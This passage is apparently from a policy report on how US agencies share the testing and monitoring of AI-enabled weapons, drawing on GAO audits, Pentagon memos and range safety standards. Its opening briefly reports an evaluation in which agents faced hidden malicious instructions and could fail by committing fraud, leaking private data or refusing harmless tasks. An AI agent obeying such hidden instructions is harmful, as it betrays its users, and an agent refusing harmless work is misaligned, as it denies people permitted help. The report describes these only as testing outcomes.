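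Some failures had little to do with the models. The logs showed signs of a fault in the test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail.

The exercise also tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. An agent could fail either by doing something harmful or by refusing a harmless task, so a single failure rate mixed dangerous agents with unhelpful ones. When the user's request was harmless, the models resisted malicious instructions hidden in their material better in Farsi than in English. Canadian reviewers suspected that the models were just worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

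These exercises used chatbots and software agents, most of them now old, so the scores can't be applied to munitions. But the same problems probably arise in weapons testing. For example, testers have to decide whether a munition that breaks off an attack has behaved safely or failed its mission.

### Which differences are worth keeping?

A difference between agencies is worth keeping if it lets one find something another would miss. The security assessors found the munition's open maintenance port because they looked at the munition as a saboteur would, and 3,000 more flights would not have revealed it. If every agency ran the same flights and used the same scoring software, their agreement would mean little because they would share the same blind spots, as the agencies that used the Department of Homeland Security's template did.

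Planned variation is also useful. The range of reading scores, from 73 to 83 per cent, shows how much careful prompting can improve the model's performance, which is worth knowing about any system that skilled users will operate. The first gap in the maths scores came from the teams' code rather than the model, and it disappeared once they compared their code.

Agencies can often find out why their results differ by first running a small set of identical cases with identical settings. If they disagree on these shared cases, the cause is probably their equipment or scoring. If they agree on them but disagree in their own later tests, one agency may have found a real weakness in the system. Running shared cases costs little for software. For munitions, it could mean 20 shared flights, or having two teams score the same recordings.

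When agencies use different units, leave out the software version, or define an error in their own way, this usually only makes their results impossible to compare. Agencies could standardise all three without giving up any of their methods.

### What a common record would contain

The network finished its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. It covers how to make results comparable, from the settings under which a model produces its answers to the criteria for scoring them, as well as which logs to keep. NAAIMES (2026), as the network now abbreviates its name, wrote it mainly for independent evaluators of advanced AI, so a weapons program would have to add things like terrain, weather and jamming. For the example munition, a short record of the flight trials could look like this:

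| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version tested | Classifier 2.1 on the production processor, with link software 1.4 |
| Conditions | 290 flights over desert and 10 over farmland, in daylight, without jamming or decoys |
| Measure | Attacks on anything other than an armoured vehicle, per launch |
| Result | 0 in 300 |
| Uncertainty | At 95% confidence, no more than about 1% overall and 26% over farmland, if future launches resemble the trials |

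The security official could see at once that the repaired maintenance port requires link software 1.5, which nobody has used in flight. The intelligence analysts could see that the trials included no decoys. A lawyer who had assumed the munition was well tested near farms would learn that the evidence came from ten flights.

The uncertainty entry should cover variation due to the test settings as well as chance. In the pilot exercise, the institutes found it helpful to report a range of scores across different ways of prompting the model. For the munition, the entry could give the error rate under both a strict and a lenient rule for discarding flights.

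Recording a test's purpose would also help other agencies tell whether the result answers their own questions. According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's AI evaluation institute advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision.

Secrecy limits how much agencies can share. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding details such as cyber or weapons datasets. Being open about methods is harder for munitions, because the test conditions could help an enemy build decoys. The full record might go only to people with the right clearance. Other offices could still learn that decoy trials took place, which version flew, and whether it stayed within its limit.

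## What goes wrong when agencies share the monitoring?

A shared test record helps only if someone fills it in, passes it on and acts on it. Most of the public evidence on whether American agencies do this comes from audits by GAO, the congressional watchdog. The audits cover committees, staff and contracts rather than strikes, so they can show where monitoring is weak but not how much harm the weaknesses have done.

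### Ten projects out of 378

On 14 October 2026 GAO published an audit of "responsible AI", the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. A 2021 memo from the deputy secretary set out six tenets for this work, which include oversight across the department, verification and real-time monitoring. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon, including the Army, the Marine Corps and the Defense Intelligence Agency, and asked each about one AI project. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

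| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has your office identified risks in using the system in operations? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
| Will the system's outputs get continuous monitoring after fielding? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |

The four offices that identified no risks are more worrying than the six that identified some, because a team that looks for risks usually finds them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. That may also explain why three offices didn't know about monitoring. But a team that doesn't consider monitoring until fielding may find that its software doesn't record the data it needs, or that its contract doesn't entitle it to see them.

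Ten projects are too few to show how common any of this is. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. GAO selected the ten organisations and doesn't claim that the results apply to the whole department. Even if it had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

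The survey also predates Secretary Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy. It ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, so it can't show whether his push for speed made monitoring better or worse.

A second measure covers the whole department. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 actions in the Pentagon's 2022 plan to put the tenets into practice were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). That count treats all actions alike. One of the first completed was to have each part of the Pentagon name a person to lead the work, which is presumably much easier than building tools to monitor a fielded weapon.

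GAO recommended that the Pentagon give its coordinating council a charter and address a staff shortage in the division that runs the council. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. GAO gives no completion date.

### How a warning gets lost

Suppose that the Army and the Marine Corps both use the example munition, and an Army crew sees one dive at a tractor whose engine has been running since dawn. The Marines need to know before they launch theirs. The warning could fail to reach them in several ways:

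| What goes wrong | What happens to the warning |
|---|---|
| Unclear authority | Nobody has the job of telling the Marines |
| Reorganisation | The office that used to pass on warnings has new duties |
| Scarce staff | The report waits for someone to read it |
| Secrecy | The report is on a network that the Marines' engineers can't use |
| Suppliers' control of data | The Army has no right to share the munition's images |
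| Incentives not to report | The crew records a strike on an "unidentified vehicle" |
| Fast-changing software | The Marines have another version, and nobody knows if the warning applies |

Agencies can also disagree because they use different methods, but here they never get as far as comparing results.

### Nobody's job

The Pentagon has known for years that its division of labour on AI is unclear. In March 2022 GAO recommended that it define which organisations do what when they work together on AI, and the Pentagon agreed. Officials later promised a charter for the department's chief AI office by October 2024, followed by a directive on other organisations' roles. The charter came out in November 2024. The directive was still unfinished in August 2026, when officials estimated they would finish it by April 2027.

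GAO has closed the other six recommendations from that audit, including one on common terminology. Agreeing on terminology may be easier because it doesn't take work or authority away from anyone.

The tenets have little force. Czyz described the document that contains them as "a memo", not a department instruction, so it does not bind project managers in the way that Directive 3000.09's requirement for senior review does. The January 2026 strategy also changed what "responsible AI" covers, to include using models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. One office can now add safeguards while another removes them, and both can claim to practise responsible AI.

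The Responsible AI Working Council, which has brought parts of the Pentagon together since 2021, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other work had taken priority, including guidance on generative AI. Four organisations told the auditors that collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of the audit, the Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work under the 2022 plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, struggled to find out what others had done.

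The council has started meeting again, but no document defines its members' duties or how often they must meet. GAO warns that the council could lapse again. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that the department would then struggle to resolve problems such as different readings of the same guidance.

A charter would probably help, but it wouldn't remove the cause the officials gave, which was that the people who organised the council were busy. The recommendations on the charter and on staffing therefore depend on each other, and staffing is probably the harder one.

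### A new boss and seven empty posts

On 14 August 2025, the last day of GAO's survey, the deputy secretary made the chief AI office report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering instead of directly to him. He wrote in a memo that the move carried out a White House instruction to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The office had replaced the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center only in 2022.

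Reorganisation can improve coordination, since one official can now settle disputes that used to go to the deputy secretary. But it delayed the document on roles, because the charter had to be rewritten first. It also gives another job to the under secretary who oversees the minimum thresholds for autonomous weapons.

The office's Responsible AI Division is allowed ten staff, including an AI ethicist, but had only three in February 2026, or one for every 126 reported uses of AI. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the other posts while the restructuring continued. The division's staff don't have to inspect each system, because the services and agencies do most of that work, but they are supposed to supply the guidance and tools.

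The division and its head have other work too. *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the head, says that the division also issued the department's policy on generative AI and leads its adversarial testing of the most advanced models. Johnson also chairs a White House working group on AI assurance. An urgent White House request can easily delay a council meeting that no rule requires, and outsiders may not notice the delay for months.

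Hiring is harder because the Pentagon hasn't fully identified the AI specialists it already has. GAO recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for doing so. The Pentagon planned to label AI jobs in its records by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish.

Civilian agencies have the same shortage. GAO's April 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, reports that officials at all five agencies GAO interviewed had trouble getting help from experts such as data scientists. Staff at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to work out how to compare bids for software to help decide benefits claims. Agencies that compete for the same few specialists may all end up with too few people to read one another's results.

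### Secret lists and incomplete ones

An office can't ask for a system's monitoring results if it doesn't know the system exists. GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's early inventory of its AI projects left out classified ones. Secrecy also limits access to the tools for checking AI. In the 2025 survey, the Marine Corps said the responsible-AI tools weren't available on its classified systems, where a good deal of targeting work presumably takes place.

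Figures from civilian agencies give some idea of how much AI use is kept secret. In 2023, GAO examined 23 agencies, not including the Pentagon. They reported 1,241 current and planned uses of AI but considered more than 350 too sensitive to identify publicly, according to CNN's *The US government plans to go all-in on using AI* (2023). The State Department could publicly name only 10 of its 71 uses. Hiding a system from the public doesn't necessarily hide it from other agencies, and GAO did get the totals, but every restriction means someone needs clearance or permission before comparing results.

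Secrecy is only one reason the lists are poor. Only 5 of 20 civilian inventories gave complete information on each use, according to FedScoop's *Most agency AI inventories are ‘not fully comprehensive and accurate,’ GAO reports*. Two inventories listed technology that wasn't AI. Agencies blamed staff errors and different readings of the same instructions. The Department of Veterans Affairs departed from the standard form because some of its projects fitted none of the permitted answers and the form had no "other" option.

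### When the supplier holds the data

The April 2026 audit examined 13 AI purchases in detail, using 44 contracts and agreements. Four came from the Pentagon, four from the Department of Homeland Security, three from Veterans Affairs and two from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole government. The Pentagon's four included Maven and Cyclops, a system meant to improve targeting on the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicle.

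The clearest case of a supplier's control over data sharing comes from disaster relief. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought software that assesses damage to buildings from aerial pictures. It couldn't share the results with the states and other federal agencies working on the same disasters because it hadn't obtained certain data rights when it awarded the contract. No secrecy rule or rivalry between agencies was involved. The Army could have the same problem if it bought 2,000 munitions without the right to share the munitions' images with the Marines.

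An agency that is allowed to share its information may still have little to share. The Air Force told GAO that it couldn't get enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models. An outside reviewer can then learn that a weapon attacked a tractor, but not whether its classifier's training images included any tractors.

Hurried contracts make this worse. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the software as soon as possible. Officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliveries. They have since begun adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts. They also met for two days with lawyers and contracting staff to discuss data rights, and still wanted more training afterwards.

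For another project, FEMA had a deadline and used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. That was probably reasonable, but it meant FEMA couldn't monitor the software by requiring the supplier to test it after the award.

### Lessons that nobody wrote down

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to contribute what they learned from buying AI to a shared online collection that GSA would build. A year later GAO reported that the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA itself weren't ready to contribute, because none of their policies required anyone to collect the lessons. GAO's sample of 13 purchases is too small to represent the government, but it based this finding on the four agencies' policies.

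FEMA's damage software shows how knowledge of a fault can be lost. Staff noticed that the software was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions that didn't resemble its training images. They told the supplier but kept no record of the feedback. FEMA then extended the software's use for another year, during which staff elsewhere could have relied on it without knowing about the problem. It had retired the software by February 2026. A munition trained on images of vehicles in the desert and then used over farmland could fail in much the same way, with worse consequences.

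Veterans Affairs also lost the lessons of a failed project. In January 2023 it retired software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey answers, because the improvement didn't justify the cost. Nobody wrote up why, although the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. Failed projects are particularly easy to forget because their teams have usually moved on and no one is asking for a report.

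All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to require staff to collect lessons. Homeland Security planned to change its guidance by July 2026.

These omissions were probably oversights, but people can also have reasons not to report an incident. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots and controllers to report safety problems and offered them limited protection from punishment. It soon concluded that its role as an enforcer would discourage reports, because pilots would be confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences.

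An army crew has further reasons not to report a wrong strike. If reporting one automatically stops further launches, the crew may lose the weapon it needs to defend itself. The program manager may have to ask a more senior official to accept a higher risk, and the manufacturer may lose the next order. A strict rule about stopping launches could therefore mean that commanders hear about fewer mistakes.

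Uneven reporting also makes comparisons between agencies misleading. Suppose the munition attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 per cent of launches in both services. If the Army reports half of these mistakes and the Marines report a tenth, the Army's recorded rate will be five times the Marines'. An official who compared the two rates might restrict the Army's use of the munition, even though the Army had only reported more of its mistakes.

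GAO's survey has a similar weakness because it relied on offices to describe their own projects. Nobody can tell from the answers whether the four offices that identified no risks had looked carefully, hadn't looked, or preferred not to say.

### Reviews of software that no longer exists

GAO published its October audit 14 months after the survey closed. If engineers retrained the example munition every month, they would have released about 14 new versions by then. A finding about how often a classifier errs might go out of date in that time, although an audit of staffing and policies doesn't go out of date that quickly.

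Buying software can take even longer. Leaders at Veterans Affairs said an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award. Staff on Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by maintenance doesn't fit AI.

Sharing the monitoring also adds a delay. Each service approves updates on its own schedule, so the Army may be using version 2.3 of the classifier while the Marines still have 2.1. A warning about one version may not apply to the other, and someone has to repeat the test on the other version to find out.

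GSA runs the same set of tests on successive versions of commercial chatbots, partly to see whether a new version is worth its higher price. These tests are relatively easy to repeat because they can run on a computer overnight. The services could test each new version of a munition on recorded images, but they would still need some flights to learn how it behaves in the air.

### Cuts at the test office

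The Pentagon's director of operational testing approves test plans for major weapons in all the services, and the director's office wrote the department's manual on operational testing of AI. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from about 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive.

Hegseth said an internal review had found work in the office that was redundant, inessential or not required by law, and that this work was slowing the fielding of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

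The official case has some merit. The services' own test organisations run the trials, and the office kept its legal duties. If its staff were mostly repeating analysis that the services had already done well, the cut would do little harm.

But the office also sees test results from all the services, which no service can easily do for itself, so it might notice that an Army munition and a Navy drone misidentify the same kind of vehicle. With half the staff, its analysts have less time to ask why 290 of 300 flights took place over desert. It is hard to tell how much the cut has affected AI weapons in particular, because test reports don't show flaws that nobody looked for.

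Auditors have argued that testing can become both faster and better. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that in December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies, with the aim of getting weapons to troops sooner. This suggests that the test office's work is compatible with quick fielding, though it doesn't justify keeping every post in the office.

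### Is overlapping oversight wasteful?

Hegseth's reasoning about the test office applies to coordination in general. In a January 2026 speech, he called "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" unacceptable. The complaint has some merit, since each extra reviewer can cause delay. A committee may also weaken a clear warning until everyone can accept it.

GAO itself recommends reducing duplication. It estimates that Congress and federal agencies could save between $132 billion and $251 billion by acting on its open recommendations about overlap, fragmentation and inefficiency, according to FEDmanager's *GAO: Hundreds of Billions in Savings Still Sitting on the Table*. Very little of that is likely to concern AI monitoring, but duplicated monitoring can waste money in the same way.

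Overlap can make oversight worse. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, argued in 2004 that adding guards to a nuclear site may reduce its security if each relies on the others. The same could happen with reviewers. Suppose one office working alone would catch 80 per cent of dangerous flaws. Two offices working independently would catch 96 per cent. But if each assumes the other is checking and catches only half of the flaws, together they will catch 75 per cent, fewer than the single office.

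This is a good reason to be clear about who checks what, but a weaker reason to stop meeting. If the Pentagon's council had 20 members and met for two hours every month (an invented size and schedule), the meetings would take 480 person-hours a year, or about a quarter of one person's working time, plus preparation. During the real council's gap, four organisations had problems that it might have helped with. GAO didn't estimate the cost of those problems, so nobody can show that the meetings would have been worth the time, but they wouldn't have had to achieve much to be worth it.

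Whether overlapping tests are wasteful depends on what the second set adds. If the Army has flown the munition 300 times over desert without an error, and the Marines do the same, the combined upper limit on the error rate falls from about 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. That is a modest gain for 300 flights, and it provides almost no evidence about farmland. If the Marines instead fly their 300 over farmland without an error, the upper limit there falls from 26 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the Marines can only choose the more useful flights if the Army has told them where it flew.

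## Which arrangements help agencies work together?

The Marines could make better use of the Army's flights if both services had to show that the munition met the same limit. America's test ranges already work roughly this way. They share limits on how much danger a rocket or missile test may pose to people, but each range calculates that danger by its own method.

### The same limits at every range

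The limits appear in the Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023). The council's members include Army, Navy, Air Force and Space Force sites as well as NASA. A casualty here means someone seriously injured or killed.

| Limit | Public | People needed for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person becomes a casualty, per mission | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
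| Expected casualties in the whole group, per mission | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| Expected casualties in the whole group, per year | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The group limits matter when a test puts many people at slight risk. If a missile test exposes 1,000 members of the public to a risk of one in a million each, the expected number of casualties is 0.001. That is ten times the group limit, even though each person's risk is within the individual limit.

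In 2016 the FAA, the civil aviation regulator, set a matching limit for commercial space launches of 0.0001 expected casualties per launch from debris, toxic gas and blast combined. It did so partly to bring its standards closer to those of other federal agencies. The civil rules are binding, unlike the ranges' advisory standard. For example, an operator may begin a reentry only if every risk to the public meets the criteria, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, last checked for updates in May 2025.

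The ranges could agree on these figures partly because the council bases them on comparisons with other risks, so no range had to accept another's opinion of what is safe. The council compares the public's risk with the background risk that people face, without choosing it, from other activities that the government controls and the country needs, and it compares the risk to mission staff with the risk in other dangerous jobs. It also helps that all the ranges measure risk as people hurt per mission.

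The ranges gave up very little, because a commander can still exceed a limit if the mission is important enough and there is a formal waiver, preferably written in advance. In return, a program that tests at several ranges has one set of limits to plan for, which can save money.

One of the council's shortcuts would be dangerous if used elsewhere. The council acknowledges that the uncertainty in a calculated launch risk can span several orders of magnitude, but a launch range doesn't have to calculate it if the risk estimate is below a third of the main collective limit. A factor of three is a small margin for errors that large, and it is defensible mainly because the council's recommended methods typically overestimate the danger. For the example munition, no wrong strikes in 300 flights gives an estimate of zero, which is below a third of any limit even though the true rate could be almost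 1 per cent.

The shared limits also apply only to tests and exclude drones. Flights of the example munition would probably come under the Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a separate guide for commanders deciding whether a drone is safe to fly on their range.

The ranges' numerical limits would not work in combat. If 1 launch in 100 hits a civilian vehicle with two people in it, the expected number of casualties is 0.02 per launch, 200 times the ranges' limit for the public. A range can usually meet its limit by keeping people out of the area, but a commander in a war often can't.

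The services could still copy the arrangement by agreeing to count people hit by mistake per launch, setting one limit for each kind of operation, and letting each service choose its own tests. They would need a basis for the limit other than background risk. They might use the harm done by the weapon that the munition replaces, though they would then have to measure that harm too.

### One safety file for several services

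A joint review combines more of the work. The Department of Defense's *Joint Services Weapon Safety Review (JSWSR) Process* (2014) gives the procedure for reviewing weapons that two or more parts of the department intend to use. Joint boards evaluate each weapon, mainly from a single "safety data package". The department's *DoD Safety Data Package Preparation Guide* explains how to prepare this package. Reviewers from different services therefore start from the same evidence, and the program doesn't have to write a new package for each service.

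Agencies can share a file and still make separate decisions. The Department of the Air Force requires its own chief of safety to certify the safety analysis of any new non-nuclear munition, "regardless of source", before the munition enters the inventory. To adopt the Army's munition, the Air Force would need this certification and a separate legal review.

This second check may be worth having because an air base might store the munitions close to fuelled aircraft, a hazard that an Army unit in a field doesn't have. The Air Force can look for such differences without repeating the Army's 300 flights.

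The joint review covers weapons, ammunition and anything containing explosives. The headquarters program that assigns the munition its search area contains no explosives, so it may fall outside both this review and Directive 3000.09.

### Accepting another agency's approval

Secretary Hegseth went further for counter-drone systems, which find, jam or shoot down drones. In a memo dated 28 September 2026, he told the department to reuse earlier approvals wherever possible. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's announcement, which gives these rules:

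- A service may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk".
- Lawyers should generally finish a review within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and share it.
- Officials should use interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests support a low or manageable risk.
- Officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and an applicant who has waited 30 days for an answer must notify the Secretary's office.

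Not all of these systems use AI. But an AI-enabled gun that defends a base against drones under an operator's supervision is exempt from senior review, so the safety and legal reviews may be the main checks on it.

There is a good case for speeding up reviews. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) warned the Secretary in January about weaknesses in the protection of American bases. If a second review of a jammer already in use elsewhere takes four months, the base goes without the jammer for that time. Some reviews are also unnecessary. According to ExecutiveGov, the memo exempts systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review.

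When agencies copy one another's approvals, one agency's mistake can spread. Suppose ten commands want the same jammer, and any review has a 1 in 10 chance of missing a certain fault. If one command does the review and the other nine copy its approval, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all ten field a faulty jammer and nobody knows. If each command does its own review, on average one will field a faulty jammer, the same average as with a shared review, but another command will almost certainly have found the fault and can warn it.

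This assumes the ten reviews are independent. If they all rely on the same test data, nine of them are mostly wasted. A single approved configuration also helps later, because a fault found at one base applies to all the others.

A sensible rule would treat new surroundings as a material change until someone had checked them. A jammer that worked safely at a desert base might disrupt airliners' navigation if another base used it beside an airport, even if the equipment, settings and job were the same. The command that receives the approval wouldn't have to repeat the tests, but it should get the full record and list how its own site differs.

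A later agreement partly deals with the airport. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced it on 9 November. The FAA will assess the safety of proposed counter-drone systems, share data on unsafe conditions and recommend ways to reduce the risk. If it still isn't satisfied, it can take its own measures, including restricting airspace.

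This is a good division of work because the FAA looks for something the Pentagon's weapon engineers might miss. But the departments have not published the agreement, and they mention no power to forbid a system in their press release. Closing airspace protects passengers at the airlines' expense, so the command that chose the jammer has less reason to choose a safer one.

### Who has to explain a decision?

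Anyone who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The department's announcement doesn't require an explanation for an approval, so a reviewer with doubts can avoid writing one by approving the request.

The memo's corrected copy, dated 5 November, kept this imbalance. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". They could just as easily record a "risk of action" for each approval, with the expected harm and the evidence for it, so that a commander would have both figures.

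The correction mostly concerned lawyers. Hegseth removed references to a deputy general counsel for the Pentagon's unmanned-systems programs and to that lawyer's role in coordinating fielding reviews. Completed legal reviews now go to the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. An office still using the September copy could therefore send its reviews to the wrong lawyer less than six weeks after the memo came out.

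The shared archive may be the most useful part of the memo. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will hold technical data, common hazard assessments, approved safety measures and threat intelligence for use in all counter-drone weapon safety reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, the task force had already adopted standard guidelines in March for testing counter-drone technology, so the results in the archive should be easier to compare.

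### One subject for each agency

Agencies can also avoid repeating work by covering different subjects. In October 2024, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) divided the testing of advanced commercial AI models among several agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, was the main contact for companies. The NSA was to test for offensive cyber capabilities in classified settings, and the Energy Department for nuclear and radiological dangers. Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to jointly plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

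Dividing the work by subject gave each one to people who knew it, and gave companies an obvious place to start. But some dangers span more than one subject. If a model helps someone hack into a chemical plant and release a toxic gas, the cyber testers might see only the break-in and the chemists only the gas. The division also did little for weapons, because none of the subjects covered how reliably a model performs a military task.

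President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance in June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from cautious governance first to fast adoption first. That is a fair description of the new policy's emphasis, but the White House also gave agencies several tasks to complete together. Three of them concern the oversight and testing of AI:

| Task | Who must complete it | Deadline |
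|---|---|---|
| A policy for governing AI in national security systems | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office | 3 September 2026 |
| A joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | The Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director | 3 October 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing and evaluating AI | The Secretary of War, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |

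It is unclear whether the agencies have delivered any of these. The strategy and the testing methods go to White House officials before publication, and some methods may stay secret, so the agencies could have finished both without the public knowing.

Standard testing methods would let agencies compare results on the same kind of system, which would address a problem that NSM-25's division left open. The risk strategy may be narrower than its name suggests. Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, and it is supposed to establish "baseline AI security practices". A strategy written only for that purpose would not cover wrong strikes that happen without a security breach.

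Two smaller tasks might also help. The Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence must start joint exchanges of AI data and models for people on different secure networks. The Marines' engineers could then see a warning that would otherwise stay on the Army's network. A plan for shared computing facilities should also include an AI test range, if Congress pays for it.

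The memorandum defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting, analysing and correcting malfunctions, but the term doesn't appear anywhere else in the published text. The classified annex may assign this work to an agency. If it doesn't, no agency is required to do the work, even though they share a definition of it.

### One body in charge

In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress tried giving one body the lead. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), examines two bodies that the act requires the Pentagon to create.

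One arrangement is a team under the Pentagon's chief AI officer that must develop a standard way to assess the department's AI models. The Pentagon was due to set up the team by June 2026. The team must finish the method by June 2027 and assess the major systems by January 2028. It can settle disagreements about units and definitions for the whole department, and it must set up ways for different parts of the Pentagon to work together on testing.

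The White House told the Pentagon to update its buying procedures by early October 2026 so that the newest models could arrive quickly. The common method is not due until eight months after that deadline, and Basumallik and colleagues note that it is unclear how officials will coordinate it with the new procedures.

A "major" system must also have at least 500 users a year in the department. User count seems a poor measure of risk. A scheduling assistant with 600 users would meet this requirement, but a targeting program with 40 users that assigned search areas to hundreds of munitions would not. Basumallik and colleagues similarly argue that the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

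The other body is a steering committee for future AI, led by the deputy secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. It must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 on how the department should evaluate and govern much more advanced systems. Its leaders have enough authority to make the services cooperate, but the law requires the committee to meet only once every three months. The deadline for creating it was 1 April 2026, but no public document showed by the end of June that it existed. The Pentagon didn't have to announce the committee, so it may have been created on time.

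### Can the command that fields drones also monitor them?

The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would be a much stronger lead body. In a memo dated 30 November 2026, the officials setting it up gave themselves until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces and until 31 December to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress. According to Vincent, they wrote that the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act.

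Establishing AUTOWARCOM may be difficult. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts about the effort. The president can create the command without a new law, as National Law Review explains, but the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation.

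A single command would have advantages as a monitor. It could keep the Army and the Marines on the same version of the munition's software and collect reports from both. After a mistaken strike, it could warn every crew within an hour, without waiting for a committee to meet.

But its approved mission is to build and sustain cost-effective uncrewed weapons rapidly while "winning the cost exchange", which roughly means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. The wording Vincent quotes includes nothing about unintended engagements. A commander whose success depends on delivering thousands of drones has a strong reason to treat a wrong strike as an isolated case. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict of interest when it both promoted and licensed reactors.

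Counter-drone systems already have a similar arrangement. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* puts the counter-drone task force under the official who oversees the department's drone programs. The task force coordinates safety reviews and receives the explanations for refusals. Yet Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as moving urgently and delivering capabilities to troops. National Law Review reports that, under the plans for drones, one joint task force would handle operational testing, training and deployment.

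The test ranges offer a better model. Before a program can fire a missile, it has to satisfy a range commander, who is responsible for safety and can refuse. The range and the program still work together, and most tests presumably go ahead. Similarly, the Autonomous Warfare Command could collect the data and suspend launches on its own authority. Someone outside the command would see the same raw reports and decide whether launches could resume. The Pentagon's director of operational testing would be a natural choice for this role, although the office would need more staff.

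### GAO's checklist

GAO has published eight leading practices for collaboration between agencies, which it last revised in 2023. It drew them from research, experts and its own audits, so they have more behind them than common sense, but nobody has shown in an experiment that following them prevents accidents. Applied to these cases, they look like this:

| Practice | A case that follows it | A case that falls short |
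|---|---|---|
| Define common outcomes | The ranges share numerical limits | The new command's published mission has no goal for reducing wrong strikes |
| Ensure accountability | Every barrier to a counter-drone approval must have an owner and a deadline | Nobody has to explain an approval |
| Bridge organisational cultures | The ranges agree on what a casualty is | The joint risk strategy starts from the security specialists' idea of risk |
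| Identify and sustain leadership | The model-assessment team has one leader and lasts until the end of 2030 | The steering committee closes at the end of 2027 |
| Clarify roles and responsibilities | When a mission crosses several ranges, they document who is responsible for each phase | No published task covers AI incident response |
| Include relevant participants | The FAA assesses counter-drone systems | The June memorandum is not addressed to the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI |
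| Share resources and information | The counter-drone task force keeps a common archive | The steering committee has no staff or budget of its own |
| Put agreements in writing and update them | The ranges publish and revise their standard | The five departments keep their counter-drone agreement private |

Test ranges do best, but they also have the easiest job because their missions are short, they control the ground, and hurting a bystander never helps a test succeed. Gaps in other arrangements still matter, as the lapse of the Pentagon's responsible-AI council suggests.

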